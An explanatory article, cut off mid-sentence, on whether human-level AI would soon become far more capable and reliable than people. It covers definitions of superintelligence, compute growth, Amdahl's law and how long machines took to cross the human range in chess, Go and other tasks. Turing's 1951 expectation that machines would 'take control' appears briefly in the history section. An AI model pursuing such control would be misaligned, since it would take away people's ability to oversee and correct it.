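# Would human-level AI become far smarter and less fallible than people? The arguments and the evidence

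## What is being claimed about machines and human intelligence?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do work that takes thought when people do it, such as playing chess, translating a letter or proving a theorem. For decades, each machine did only one such job. A long-standing goal of the field is to build a single machine that can do nearly all of them about as well as a person. Since the early 1950s, a number of writers have predicted that such a machine would soon become far more intelligent than anyone alive, and many people assume that it would also make fewer mistakes. Other writers think the prediction is confused, wrong, or right only about some kinds of work. Much of the disagreement is about what words such as "intelligent" mean.

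### Human-level AI and superintelligence

A human-level AI is one that does most cognitive tasks (thinking, as opposed to lifting or running) about as well as a typical person. Many writers call it artificial general intelligence, or AGI. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI company Google DeepMind, defines the typical person as the median one, so on a given task about half of people would do better than the machine and half worse. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) had described such machines as having common sense and an effective ability to learn, reason and plan across many kinds of problem. The DeepMind definition is easier to check, because one can in principle give a machine and a sample of people the same tasks and compare the results, while it is less obvious how to test for common sense.

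The median person cannot prove a new theorem, speak Finnish or read an X-ray. A machine could therefore be human-level by this definition and still fall well short of what a hospital or law firm expects of its staff.

Superintelligence is an AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, but this definition leaves unclear which people it must surpass. The statistician I. J. Good used the best individual as the standard. His 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, called a machine "ultraintelligent" if it could far surpass "any man however clever" in every intellectual activity.

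*Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to Bostrom's book, summarises three ways he thought a machine might be better than a person. It might do what a person does, only faster. It might consist of many smaller intellects that divide the work among them. Or it might do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all, just as people do work that other animals cannot. Speed alone may not add much. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) had already doubted that running a dog's mind at enormous speed for a thousand years of its own time would produce any human insight. He called fast thinking alone "weak superhumanity" and reserved "strong superhumanity" for a mind of a better kind.

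Genewein and colleagues set a much higher standard for superintelligence than Good did. Their superintelligence has to outperform groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years, on virtually all tasks that people care about. Ten thousand experts working for ten years do 100,000 years of work. The machine should also take at most a tenth of the time, which is one year. They compare it with groups because a single AI can run as millions of copies at once, and it is hard to say whether those copies are one mind or many, so they chose a standard that does not depend on the answer.

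Genewein and colleagues also limit the imaginary experts to the technology of 2010. The comparison needs some such limit because people become more capable as their tools improve. In the extreme case, people could match a superintelligence on any task by building one and asking it. The researchers also considered a test that counts a system as superintelligent once adding a large group of human helpers no longer improves its results. They set it aside because it is stricter than their own test, possibly much stricter, and because readers might conclude that people would have nothing left to do. Somebody would still have to put the machine to a use that people find worthwhile.

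The two definitions differ enough to cause arguments by themselves. A machine that far outdid the best living chemist at chemistry, the best living lawyer at law, and so on through every kind of intellectual work would meet Good's definition. It might still fail the DeepMind test, because a whole research field working for a decade achieves things that its best member could not. One person may therefore say that superintelligence is five years off and another that it is thirty, even if both expect the same machines on the same dates. A system that is superhuman in only one field meets neither definition, so AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that plays the board game Go at a superhuman level, is not a superintelligence.

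### Ability, speed and error

The prediction that human-level AI would soon leave people behind contains three claims. The ability claim is that machines will come to do things well beyond what people can do. The speed claim is that this will happen soon after AI reaches human level. The error claim, often unstated, is that such machines will be more reliable than people. Reliability here means how consistently a system succeeds at tasks it is able to do, not how hard a task it can manage at its best. Its opposite, fallibility, covers random slips, systematic errors that recur under the same conditions, and errors that an opponent provokes on purpose.

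Any one of these claims could be true while the others are false. Suppose machines improve slowly, and in 2090 one can answer physics questions that no institute can, but a fifth of its answers are wrong and physicists have to check them all. The ability claim would then be true and the other two false.

Or suppose that a machine climbs from the level of the median person to that of a good professional within six months, and that progress then stops. The climb was quick, but it ended inside the human range; Genewein and colleagues would place such a machine between their two definitions. (Strictly, nothing can pass people quickly without passing people. What can stand alone is the claim about pace, that one level follows soon after another.)

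A machine could become far more reliable than a person without becoming more able. For example, decades of engineering might produce a machine that does ordinary bookkeeping with only one wrong entry in a million, but never learns to do anything harder.

A definition of superintelligence can include a claim about consistency. Genewein and colleagues require a superintelligence to "reliably" outperform their groups of experts, so any system that met their definition would be consistent in at least the sense of beating the experts nearly every time. It could still be wrong quite often on problems where the experts are usually wrong, even if it won every comparison. Genewein and colleagues add that superintelligence would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent, since physical and computational limits would still apply to it.

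### A short history

The prediction is nearly as old as the electronic computer. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, Turing (1951) imagined a machine that learned from experience under the care of a schoolmaster. He thought that once such machines existed "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". They would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other, so he said people should expect them to take control at some stage. He also said that thinking machines would sometimes make mistakes, so he made the claims about ability and speed but not the one about error.

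Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine, one that surpassed people at every such activity, could design even better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas about AI risk, traces this argument to a paper Good wrote in 1959. Good thought it more probable than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did.

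Vinge's essay gave the idea its best-known name, "the singularity", meaning the point at which minds greater than ours drive progress and our old models of the world stop working. He had little doubt that if people could build a machine equal to themselves, they could build a better one soon afterwards. He also said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. The inventor Ray Kurzweil extrapolated the growth of computing power to forecast a later date for the singularity, which Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, gives as 2045.

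Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, disliked the word "singularity" and its quasi-religious associations, and he placed little weight on curves of past growth. He acknowledged that since the 1940s the expected date of human-level AI had moved back by about one year every year. But he thought the failure of early forecasts left open how hard the problem was. He also thought AI would probably keep improving past human level, and compared its progress to a train that passes through "Humanville Station" without slowing down. Much of the later argument is about whether there is any reason for progress to stop at that level.

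By 2017, the technology writer Kevin Kelly had disputed that intelligence is a single quantity that a machine could simply have more of, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks had published a list of errors he thought people make when predicting the future of AI. Müller cites Brooks on whether AI research is heading towards a singularity at all. Müller himself objects that Kurzweil and Bostrom seem to assume that all intelligent beings can be ranked in a single order, though neither discusses intelligence at length. He still argues that a singularity is worth discussing, because the stakes are high and even someone who thinks it unlikely might be mistaken.

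In 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raised a different doubt by arguing that AI is a "normal technology". Genewein and colleagues describe this as the possibility that even human-level AI would change the world about as much as the internet or the smartphone did, and slowly enough for societies to adapt.

### Who holds which view in 2026

By the summer of 2026, according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, Sam Altman of OpenAI believed that the singularity had arrived, Elon Musk had said the same a few weeks earlier, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had said in May that humanity was in its "foothills". The word's meaning had shifted a little by then. In these discussions, it means the point at which people can no longer keep up with how fast AI improves itself, which is mostly a claim about speed.

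Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, dismissed the talk as speculative. The scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry's forecasts, complained that none of the executives had defined the term. He does not expect a singularity this decade, and he pointed out that people can still switch the machines off. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, of the University of Sydney, reject the comparison between people and machines. They think the two do not belong on the same scale, and that we mistake the fluent speech of current systems for a sign of a mind catching up with ours.

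Bostrom's position in the same article is less clear-cut than his book might suggest. He sees the "first stirrings" of AI that improves itself, but says current systems cannot keep learning. He compares them to a brilliant, very well-educated recruit for whom every day is the first day at work.

Genewein and colleagues think it unlikely that AI would level off at or near human intelligence, at least if one counts collectives of AI systems. They are much less confident about how quickly it might move beyond that level. They say only that continued acceleration cannot be ruled out, and they list obstacles that might slow it down. Hardly anyone in this exchange argues explicitly that more capable machines will make fewer mistakes. People tend to assume it or not discuss it.

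### Why "human-level" is an awkward marker

Riemer and Peter observe that AI already far exceeds people at some tasks and is hopeless at others that any child can do. This is a problem for the idea of a human level, even if their conclusion is wrong. Researchers call this mix of superhuman, ordinary and subhuman performance in one system "jagged"; a plainer name is an uneven ability profile.

For example, a machine might count as human-level when it matches or beats the median person on at least six of ten cognitive skills. It would then qualify once its sixth-best skill reached the median. At that point it would normally be above the median on five skills, perhaps enormously above on one or two, and below it on the other four. If the rule required all ten, the machine would qualify only when its worst skill reached the median, and by then the other nine would already be past it. Unless all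 its skills improve in step, the machine will never be level with the median person on all ten at the same time.

Genewein and colleagues accept this. They expect the first human-level AI to be superhuman on many tasks from the start, because today's models are already superhuman in many respects. For example, they can take in several books in seconds. This does not trouble Genewein and colleagues much, because they think of intelligence as a continuum, roughly the average of a system's performance over every task that a computer could pose, and human level is not a special point on it.

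The speed claim is difficult to test because the time from human-level AI to superintelligence depends on when AI is counted as human-level. Under the lenient rule, this happens early, while four skills are still below the human median, and the wait for superintelligence may be long. Under the strict rule, it happens after most of the machine's skills have been improving beyond the human range for years, so the wait will look short even if no skill ever started improving faster. Two people could therefore watch the same machines improve at the same steady rate and disagree about whether the transition was slow or sudden.

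Whether a machine has reached human level is also an unreliable guide to its effects. A machine does not need every human skill to do a human job, because it can sometimes make up for a weak skill with a very strong one, for instance by trying a thousand approaches where an experienced researcher would pick the right one. A system still below human level on several skills might therefore already speed up research or displace workers, and raising its last few skills to human level might change little.

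## Why would machines pass the human level and not stop at it?

The basic argument for the ability claim is that if human level is not a special point on the scale, there is no obvious reason a machine that reached it would stay there. Two further arguments are that biology limited the human brain in ways that would not affect a machine, and that computers have advantages over brains that grow as hardware improves.

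AI Impacts (2022), a research group that studies the future of AI, argues that superhuman AI is very likely to be possible. Human-level intelligence is physically possible, since the human population as a whole can do every job that people do, even though no one person can. Nothing we know of suggests that brains are close to the limit of what is possible. People already play tic-tac-toe perfectly, and a machine could not choose lunch from a menu much better than we can, but there is plenty of room to do better than us at Go and many other tasks. Machines also have some built-in advantages over people.

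The conclusion that machines would pass the human level is weaker than it sounds. AI Impacts counts a set of AI systems as superhuman if together they match people at virtually all tasks and substantially beat them at some. Machines' abilities are so uneven that almost any AI that matched people at virtually all tasks would already meet that definition. Superintelligence requires more, and the case for it depends on how large the machines' advantages are and what they can be used for.

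### What held the brain back

*Plenty of Room Above Us*, a chapter of an online book about AI, describes the human level of intelligence as an accident of evolution. It depends partly on how slowly neurons fire, how large a skull can fit through a primate's birth canal, and how much energy the brain can get from food. A brain runs on roughly 20 watts, while a data centre that draws a gigawatt uses as much power as 50 million brains.

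Evolution also did not select for the best possible thinker. Genes spread when their carriers leave more descendants, so genes for a cleverer brain would not have spread if that brain starved its owner or killed the mother in childbirth. The size and speed of our brains therefore reflect what helped apes on the savannah reproduce, and are only weak evidence of how intelligent anything could be.

Computer hardware is much faster than neurons. AI Impacts quotes the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's summary of Bostrom, in which a neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, while an ordinary processor runs about ten million times faster, at about two billion cycles a second. Nerve signals travel at some hundreds of metres a second and light at 300 million, about a million times faster. *Plenty of Room Above Us* gives nerve signals a speed of only 75 metres a second, which makes the ratio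 four million. Slow neurons also limit how long a chain of reasoning the brain can complete quickly. At 200 firings a second, it has time for about a hundred sequential steps in half a second, so it has to do a great deal in parallel.

Faster parts do not make computers think a million times better, or even a million times faster. Desktop computers had two-gigahertz processors in the early 2000s, and nobody considered them intelligent. The brain makes up for slow parts by using an enormous number of them at once. In *Living Together* (2017), the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence cites an estimate that simulating a whole brain would take more than 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second, about a hundred million times the figure he gives for a desktop computer. That may well be too high as a measure of what the brain itself does, since imitating one kind of machine on another is wasteful.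 Still, it suggests that the brain is a very powerful computer made of slow parts. The biological argument shows that the brain's limits are not limits on intelligence in general, but not that anybody knows how to turn faster parts into a better mind.

### The advantages of being digital

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital intelligence that grow with better computers, two of which concern speed. A machine can take in and put out information much faster than a person, and better sensors and connections would widen the gap. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) estimates that a person speaking at a comfortable lecturing pace of 160 words a minute conveys about 13 bits a second, where one bit is the information in the result of a fair coin toss. A machine can also process information faster internally, either by running a chain of steps more quickly or by working through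 many chains at once. Present models do better when they use more computing power on a question, though Genewein and colleagues say the improvement levels off fairly soon.

Memory is the third advantage. A person can hold only a few things in mind at once, while a machine's working memory can grow with its hardware. Current systems have also memorised large parts of the internet.

The other three exist because a computer program is separate from the machine that runs it. An AI can move to a newer or more efficient computer, possibly without stopping. Engineers can copy it exactly, including everything it has learned. A hospital that wants ten more surgeons must wait years for ten people to train, but a company that has trained one AI surgeon can start ten more as soon as it has the computers. It can also keep backups, or pause a copy and restart it later. Finally, AI systems can share what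 they learn, because one system's experience is a record that others can store, replay and train on.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024, thinks this last advantage is enormous. A neural network stores what it has learned in the strengths of its connections, called weights. Many identical copies can each train on different data and then average the resulting changes to their weights, so every copy benefits from what all the others have seen. Hinton explains in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence* (2023) that people cannot do this because each person's knowledge depends on the peculiarities of one brain. We have to teach by having pupils imitate us, which is slow, and anything we have not passed on is lost when we die. According to the abstract for the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, averaging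 makes digital systems "millions of times more efficient than us at sharing information".

In the CEOInterviews interview *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton says that copies of a model with a trillion connections would exchange on the order of a trillion bits. A person speaking at 13 bits a second would need about 2,400 years without a break to convey that much. This comparison overstates the machines' advantage, because the figure for speech excludes everything a listener could have predicted, while Hinton's counts all the bits sent, many of which may be repetitive or useless. Companies use this kind of sharing while they train a model, but today's models generally have fixed weights once they are in use, so a million copies answering customers' questions do not automatically pool what those customers teach them. The copies can still read each other's notes, which is much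 more like the way people learn from one another.

### How quickly computing power has grown

All six advantages depend on computing power, so it matters how much more of it there will be. Genewein and colleagues estimate the growth of effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the gains from more efficient algorithms. A dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing each year. Spending on the hardware has grown by about 2.5 times a year. Better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to about a third each year, which has the same effect as tripling the hardware. Multiplying the three gives

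1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25,

which they round down to 10 times a year.

The first factor has the longest record, about six decades, and the researchers think it is perhaps the least uncertain. The estimate of 3 times a year comes partly from measurements of how much computing it took to match AlexNet, an image recognition system from 2012. Language models have shown similar or larger gains over a shorter period. The researchers also cite a more recent estimate of 6 times a year.

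Growth in spending is the factor least likely to last. If spending grew 2.5 times a year for another ten years, it would reach about 9,500 times its current level, which is more than the output of the world economy. The growth would have to slow well before then, even if AI were extremely profitable.

Small differences in the yearly rate become very large over a decade:

| Assumption | Growth per year | Growth over ten years |
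|---|---|---|
| The rounded estimate holds | 10 times | 10 billion times |
| Algorithms improve 6 times a year instead of 3 | 22.5 times | about 33 trillion times |
| Spending stops growing | 4.5 times | about 3.4 million times |
| Only the hardware improves | 1.5 times | about 58 times |

Ten-billion-fold growth would let people run ten billion copies of today's AI systems for every one they run now, which is more copies than there are human beings. This illustration comes from Genewein and colleagues, but it requires more spending than the world is likely to manage. Their more cautious case leaves out growth in spending and would still be a huge change. If algorithms kept improving, the cost of running a fixed piece of AI work would fall by at least a factor of four each year, so work that costs a billion dollars of computing today would cost less than $1,000 in ten years.

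None of these figures measures ability. If each small improvement in ability needs ten times as much effective compute as the last, then tenfold growth every year produces only steady progress. If ability instead grows in proportion to effective compute, progress would be far faster. Genewein and colleagues say that the true relationship could be either of these or anything in between. More advanced systems may also need much more computing per copy, which would mean fewer copies than the table suggests.

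### Amdahl's law

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, with 90 spent on reading, thinking and writing and 10 on waiting for cells to grow in a dish. If a machine does the reading, thinking and writing 100 times faster, those 90 days shrink to 0.9, but the cells still take 10. The whole project then takes 10.9 days, which is only about 9 times faster. An infinitely fast machine would save only another 0.9 days.

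The computer designer Gene Amdahl made this point about computers in 1967. If a share *p* of a job runs *s* times faster and the rest does not change, the whole job runs

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times faster. With *p* = 0.9 and *s* = 100, that is 1 / 0.109, or about 9.2. The share matters more than the speed. If a machine could speed up only half the work by 100 times, the whole would run about twice as fast, and if it could speed up 99% of it, about 50 times.

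Processor speed alone does not determine the pace of progress. Genewein and colleagues give many examples of work that a faster mind would still have to wait for, such as building a chip factory or seeing how a new drug affects a living body. Computers also spend much of their time moving data between chips, and as models grow this can take longer than the calculations. A thousand copies of an AI can divide a literature search between them, but they cannot shorten a series of experiments in which each depends on the previous result.

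But Amdahl's law assumes that the job keeps the same steps. A better scientist might need three experiments where an ordinary one needs thirty, or might find a way to simulate most of them. Genewein and colleagues expect that more capable systems could save experiments in this way, although nobody knows how many. Even a 9-times speedup would cut a decade of research to about 13 months. The law also bears mainly on the claim about speed, because waiting for cells to grow would delay a superhuman biologist but not make it less skilled.

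### Whether speed and copies add up to depth

Vinge's fast-thinking dog is still a good objection to these arguments. If a machine lacks an idea, or cannot form it, running the machine faster will only produce the same inadequate thoughts sooner. Adding copies seems to have the same weakness, since a million people who know no calculus might not invent it.

In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence*, Sotala defines intelligence as the ability to learn, from as little data as possible, which actions will best achieve one's goals. By this definition, animals that cannot learn to do what people do, even after intensive training, lack an ability that more time would not give them. A machine that needed a thousand examples where a person needs one might make up for it in a field with plenty of data, but it would struggle where examples are rare. Sotala still thinks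 that AI could substantially improve on human intelligence, because machines could get better at recognising patterns and simulating what might happen.

A faster machine can sometimes use its extra computing to improve its judgement, though. AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi without studying human games. It searched ahead from each position to find better moves than its network would have chosen without searching, then trained the network to choose such moves immediately. The improved network made the next search better. The method depends on rules that determine exactly who has won, and much of medicine, politics and business has no such rules.

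Genewein and colleagues also argue that even if each AI stayed at the human level, it would be hard to deny that millions or billions of copies, each running orders of magnitude faster than today's systems, were a large step up. This is reasonable because they define superintelligence by comparing a machine's results with those of tens of thousands of experts. The argument is less helpful for judging whether a machine could have an idea that no group of people would ever have. They also say it is unclear how many kinds of problem a group of AI systems could divide up effectively.

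The copies' sameness is also a problem, because they may all make the same mistakes. If three doctors each misdiagnose one patient in ten and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is wrong for only 2.8% of patients. If the three are exact copies that make the same mistakes on the same patients, the vote is wrong for 10%, and the second and third opinions add nothing. Human organisations do well partly because their members know different things, and Genewein and colleagues regard it as an open question how much near-identical AI systems can gain from working together.

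Engineers could make the copies differ by giving them different instructions or training some as specialists. The researchers say that specialisation in today's AI groups is often superficial, and that most of the benefit comes from doing things in parallel. Hinton's method of sharing works because the copies are the same network, so a change to one connection has the same effect in each. Copies that had become different enough would lose this advantage and have to teach each other in a way closer to how people do.

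### Whether builders slow down near their own level

The human level may be an accident of evolution, but AI progress might still slow near it because humans are the ones building AI. People know how to correct a machine when they can see its mistakes, but once its answers are better than theirs, they may find it harder to tell whether a change has improved it. If Martians built AI, their progress might slow near the Martian level for the same reason, even though that level would not be special to anyone else.

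Testing AI above the human level is a serious practical difficulty. Genewein and colleagues point out that researchers can no longer test such a system by comparing its work with people's, and that checking answers by hand may become impossible or much too slow. They think such problems may slow progress. Related doubts concern human training data and the abstraction barrier, the hypothesis that AI trained on human concepts cannot form fundamentally new ones.

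However, people have often built things that do a job better than they can. Nobody at DeepMind could beat AlphaGo. The builders needed a way to recognise success, which is easy in Go. A computer can also check a mathematical proof written in a suitable formal language, and anybody can see whether a program runs faster than before. A slowdown near the builders' level is more plausible in fields like literary criticism or political strategy, where the only test is often what other experts think.

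The builders are also much more capable than the median person. A modern AI company has thousands of specialists, many of them better at their work than almost anyone else, and they have powerful computers. If progress slows when machines catch up with their builders, it should slow near the level of a large organisation of experts. That is well above human-level AI as Genewein and colleagues define it, though it might be below what they call superintelligence. By then the machines may also be helping with the building, through recursive improvement, which would raise the builders' level.

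### Lawrence's argument from narrow communication

Lawrence has a different reason to doubt that a faster machine is simply a better version of a person. He thinks some of what we admire in human intelligence exists because we communicate so badly.

He measures this with an "embodiment factor", which is the amount a mind can compute divided by the amount it can communicate. For an ordinary computer, Lawrence divides ten billion operations a second by a billion bits a second and gets 10. For a person, he divides the 10<sup>18</sup> operations from the brain estimate by about 100 bits a second and gets 10<sup>16</sup>. In a version of this comparison in *R255*, a set of course notes, a computer would need about 20 minutes to communicate one second's worth of its computing, and a person would need five billion years. Lawrence (2026) still used those figures in a July talk. They are very rough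 (dividing his 2017 numbers gives about 300 million years for a person), but the gap between people and computers is so wide that the argument would hold even if the figures were off by a factor of a thousand.

Because people can share so little of what they think, each of us needs our own model of the world, including models of other people. Lawrence illustrates this with a scene a playwright described to him. A man comes home to find his partner sitting in silence. He knows that her mother has been seriously ill, and he goes to the kitchen to make her favourite hot drink. When she hears the kettle, she bursts into tears because she realises that he knows what has happened. The sound carries almost no information by itself, but it means so much to her because they already understand each other so well. Genewein and colleagues report Lawrence's later conclusion that a machine able to send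 and receive almost everything may not need such compact models and broad concepts, so it may never learn to form them, or may form very different ones.

Genewein and colleagues reply that models trained on human data do seem to understand and reason with human concepts to some degree, though they are unsure whether this is enough. Narrow communication is also not the only thing that forces a mind to simplify. A neural network has far fewer connections than it would need to memorise all its training data, so it has to find patterns that cover many cases. Even if Lawrence is right about how people came to have deep models, other pressures may produce them too. His argument also gives no reason for machines to stop at the human level. If it is correct, they might pass us on most tasks but remain poor at understanding what somebody means by putting the kettle on.

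### What "inevitable" would mean

The case above does not support the stronger claim that machines will overtake us whatever anybody decides, which may be what some people mean when they call it inevitable.

Not everything possible is feasible. AI Impacts gives the example of the exact arrangement of water in Niagara Falls ten minutes ago, which was possible but which people may never be able to recreate. It doubts that intelligence is like this, and notes that existing AI systems already do many of the things human minds do. That seems fair, and it makes superhuman AI look feasible, though that doesn't mean anyone will build it. AI Impacts expects superhuman AI to be worth at least as much as the global labour market, and its makers to keep a substantial part of that value. But it calls this step of the argument "relatively uncertain", since legal or social consequences could outweigh the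 profits.

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) examines how people came to argue that AI would inevitably transform society. This differs slightly from the claim that machines will pass the human level, but many of the same writers make both. In 1983 Vinge wrote that the singularity was more certain than the technical process that would lead to it, which he thought nobody could yet predict. Kurzweil accepted that any single technology improves quickly and then levels off, but he argued that a new one always takes over, so technology as a whole keeps growing exponentially. He traced this pattern back to the Big Bang. Bostrom was more careful in 2009, when he named two conditions, that technological progress continues and that superintelligence is feasible, and called both likely but not guaranteed.

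Past forecasts give some reason to be cautious about extrapolating from growth curves. In the early 1900s the American historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal extraction to the growth of thought, and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Sceptics have also made poor forecasts. Theodore Modis, who argues that growth of this kind always levels off, predicted in 2005 that internet use would settle at about 72% of the population. That now looks too low, since Fisher and Severini put the American figure at around 92% and rising.

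They conclude that anybody who calls the transformation inevitable has to be certain that machine intelligence is feasible and recognisable, that history will keep following the same pattern, and that technology will keep growing exponentially. They think such certainty is closer to faith than to science. They also worry that the belief could become self-fulfilling, because companies and governments that think somebody is bound to build such a machine will race to be first. These arguments count against certainty, but they do not show that the prediction is improbable, and they do not refute Bostrom's conditional version. If human-level AI is feasible, and people keep paying for better machines and do not decide to stop, machines will probably pass the human level in many abilities.

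People might decide to stop, or at least slow down. Genewein and colleagues list this among the possible obstacles to superintelligence, and suggest that serious accidents could turn the public and governments against further development. They also describe pressure to continue, since a company or country that holds back may lose ground to one that does not.

Genewein and colleagues note that some companies' safety policies allow for temporary halts or caps on ability when there is too little evidence that a system is safe. A company can adopt such a policy alone, but holding back the whole field would require rules that rival countries also followed, and the researchers think agreement on that scale may be unrealistic.

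## How quickly have machines moved from ordinary to superhuman performance?

To become far better than people at a task, a machine first has to pass through the human range, which runs from someone who has just learned the task to the best person alive. People could adjust gradually to a machine that took thirty years to cross that range, but one that crossed it in a few months might go from useless to unbeatable before they had time to plan for it.

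### The village idiot and Einstein

One argument that machines would cross the range of human intelligence quickly is that human brains are very similar. In *My Childhood Role Model*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, places a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein near the low end of a scale of intelligence that extends far beyond Einstein. The last two are very close together. He complains that people instead imagine a scale with the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other. He reasons that both men have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and that any genetic differences between them are minor compared with what separates either of them from a chimpanzee.

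Yudkowsky's essay is about how much brain designs differ, and it does not say how long engineers would need to get from one to another. Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, describes a further inference that some people draw. If the dullest and cleverest people have almost the same brain design, they argue, an AI that matches the dullest should match the cleverest almost immediately, and would be superhuman before anybody noticed that it was nearly human.

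Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, thinks this is wrong, and explains why with a yard full of rocket cars. The cars look nearly identical, but some go hundreds of miles an hour and others barely move. The slow cars are slow because something in them has broken, such as a fuel tank. They already contain nearly all the design work that a fast car needs, so a mechanic could fix one in an afternoon. A car built from scratch has none of that design work, so its builder would be wrong to expect it to be fast soon after it reaches two miles an hour, the speed of the slowest car in the yard. Making it fast might take two centuries.

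People may differ in intelligence for a similar reason. Each generation acquires new harmful mutations, and natural selection removes them. If much of the variation in intelligence comes from such mutations, its size depends on the balance between these two processes. People would then vary about as much whether a better brain was easy or nearly impossible to design, so an engineer could learn very little from that variation about how hard the task is. Grace allows an exception if the harm done by a typical mutation happens to be closely related to the difficulty of designing a slightly cleverer human.

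A reader asked her whether computers might also improve quickly by becoming better examples of a single design. She replied that the best AI at any moment is by definition the best that anyone has managed to design, and that it would be strange for its builders to have a good design and only broken copies of it. That reply looks weaker now than it did in 2015. Companies have since improved neural networks many times by making much the same design larger and training it on more data, so a design can have a lot of unused potential because nobody has yet paid for enough computing, which is expensive.

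Grace's argument removes a reason to expect a quick crossing, but it gives no reason to expect a slow one.

### How wide is the human range?

There is some evidence that people differ enormously in ability. *The range of human intelligence*, by AI Impacts, cites a 1957 study by William Shockley in which the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive. In one Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. These comparisons leave out most of the population, since few people are good enough to get a research job or enter the Putnam.

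Other evidence suggests that the range of human ability is small. A commenter in the online discussion *How Broad Is the Human Cognitive Spectrum* cites 1935 work by the psychologist David Wechsler, who compared the best and worst of a thousand people on many abilities, including running. Where the ability had a natural unit, the best were surprisingly often only two or three times better than the worst.

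Both findings can be true, because the width of the human range depends on what one measures. The fastest sprinters run 100 metres about twice as fast as mediocre runners, by AI Impacts' figures. That range is narrow if one measures speed but wide if one counts wins, since the sprinter will win every race. Intelligence may work the same way. A mathematician who is only slightly better at holding an argument in mind might finish proofs that a colleague never could, and the two would then seem very far apart if one counted proofs.

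The range also includes the effects of practice. Much of the difference between a chess champion and a beginner comes from years of study, so the range would be narrower among people who had trained equally hard. No single measure of the range's width shows how hard it is to cross, so it is more useful to look at how long machines have taken to cross it.

### Five crossings

AI Impacts has worked out crossing times for several tasks. A crossing time runs from when a program first performed about as well as a human beginner to when one matched or beat the best human performance AI Impacts could find. AI Impacts also estimated how long programs took to reach the beginner's level.

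| Task | Years to reach beginner level | Beginner level | Top human level | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | about 0 | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 years |
| Draughts (checkers) | about 5 | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 years |
| Go | up to 19 | before 1987 | 2017 | more than 30 years |
| StarCraft | about 0 | 1998 | 2018 | about 20 years |
| Recognising images (ImageNet) | at least 14 | 2012 | 2015 | 3 years |

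In the four games, programs could play like a beginner almost as soon as they could play at all, or within two decades at most, and then took between 20 and 49 years to match the best people. If the human range were narrow in engineering terms, the opposite should have happened, with machines taking a long time to reach beginner level and then moving quickly through the rest of the range. Only image recognition fits that prediction.

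Some of the dates are uncertain. *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (AI Impacts, 2020) bases its starting date on a program that the IBM engineer Arthur Samuel demonstrated on television in 1956, but nobody seems to know quite how well the program played. The end date is 1994, when the program Chinook became champion after six draws with Marion Tinsley, the best player in the world, who then withdrew because he had cancer. The draws show that Chinook was about as good as Tinsley, but not that it was better.

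The date for Go is more certain. AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) reports that by October a newer version could beat the May version in 89 games out of 100.

StarCraft, a video game in which players command armies in real time, may not belong in the table. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) lists the crossing as complete in 2018, when DeepMind's program AlphaStar beat the strong professional MaNa 5–0. But MaNa had apparently finished only 13th in that year's championship standings, and Korzekwa concludes only that AlphaStar played at a high professional level. AlphaStar's apparent skill also depends on whether it is allowed to give commands faster than human hands can.

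### Chess before and after the crossing

Chess has some of the best records because players have long measured themselves on a common scale, the Elo rating. A beginner has about 800 points and an average player about 1500. The highest human rating is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, in 2014. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) dates the rise of chess programs from beginner level to above the best human from 1957 to 2006. The first complete chess program, in 1957, seems to have played at around 800. In 2006, a program called Rybka had 2902 points, and the best human, Garry Kasparov, had 2851.

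AI Impacts dates superhuman chess to nine years after IBM's computer Deep Blue beat Kasparov in a 1997 match. It doesn't use the match itself, as many people would have, because a player can win one match against a stronger opponent.

Chess programs improved at a fairly steady pace as they passed Kasparov, neither stalling at the human level nor suddenly taking off from it. According to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, the top program on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list for 1984 had 1631 points, a little above an average player. Rybka had 2902 points 22 years later, a rise of about 58 points a year. By July 2020 the best program on the Swedish list had 3558, a further rise of about 47 points a year.

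The gap is now very large. Schüle (2026), in *CEGT*, a rating list for chess programs, gives 3612 points to Stockfish 18 running on a single processor. The defending world champion, Gukesh Dommaraju, had 2710 in November 2026, according to Sportal.bg's *Синдаров с рекордна преднина в ранглистата пред световния шампион* (2026), which puts the program 902 points ahead. A win counts as one point and a draw as half, and a player whose rating is *d* points below the opponent's should score on average

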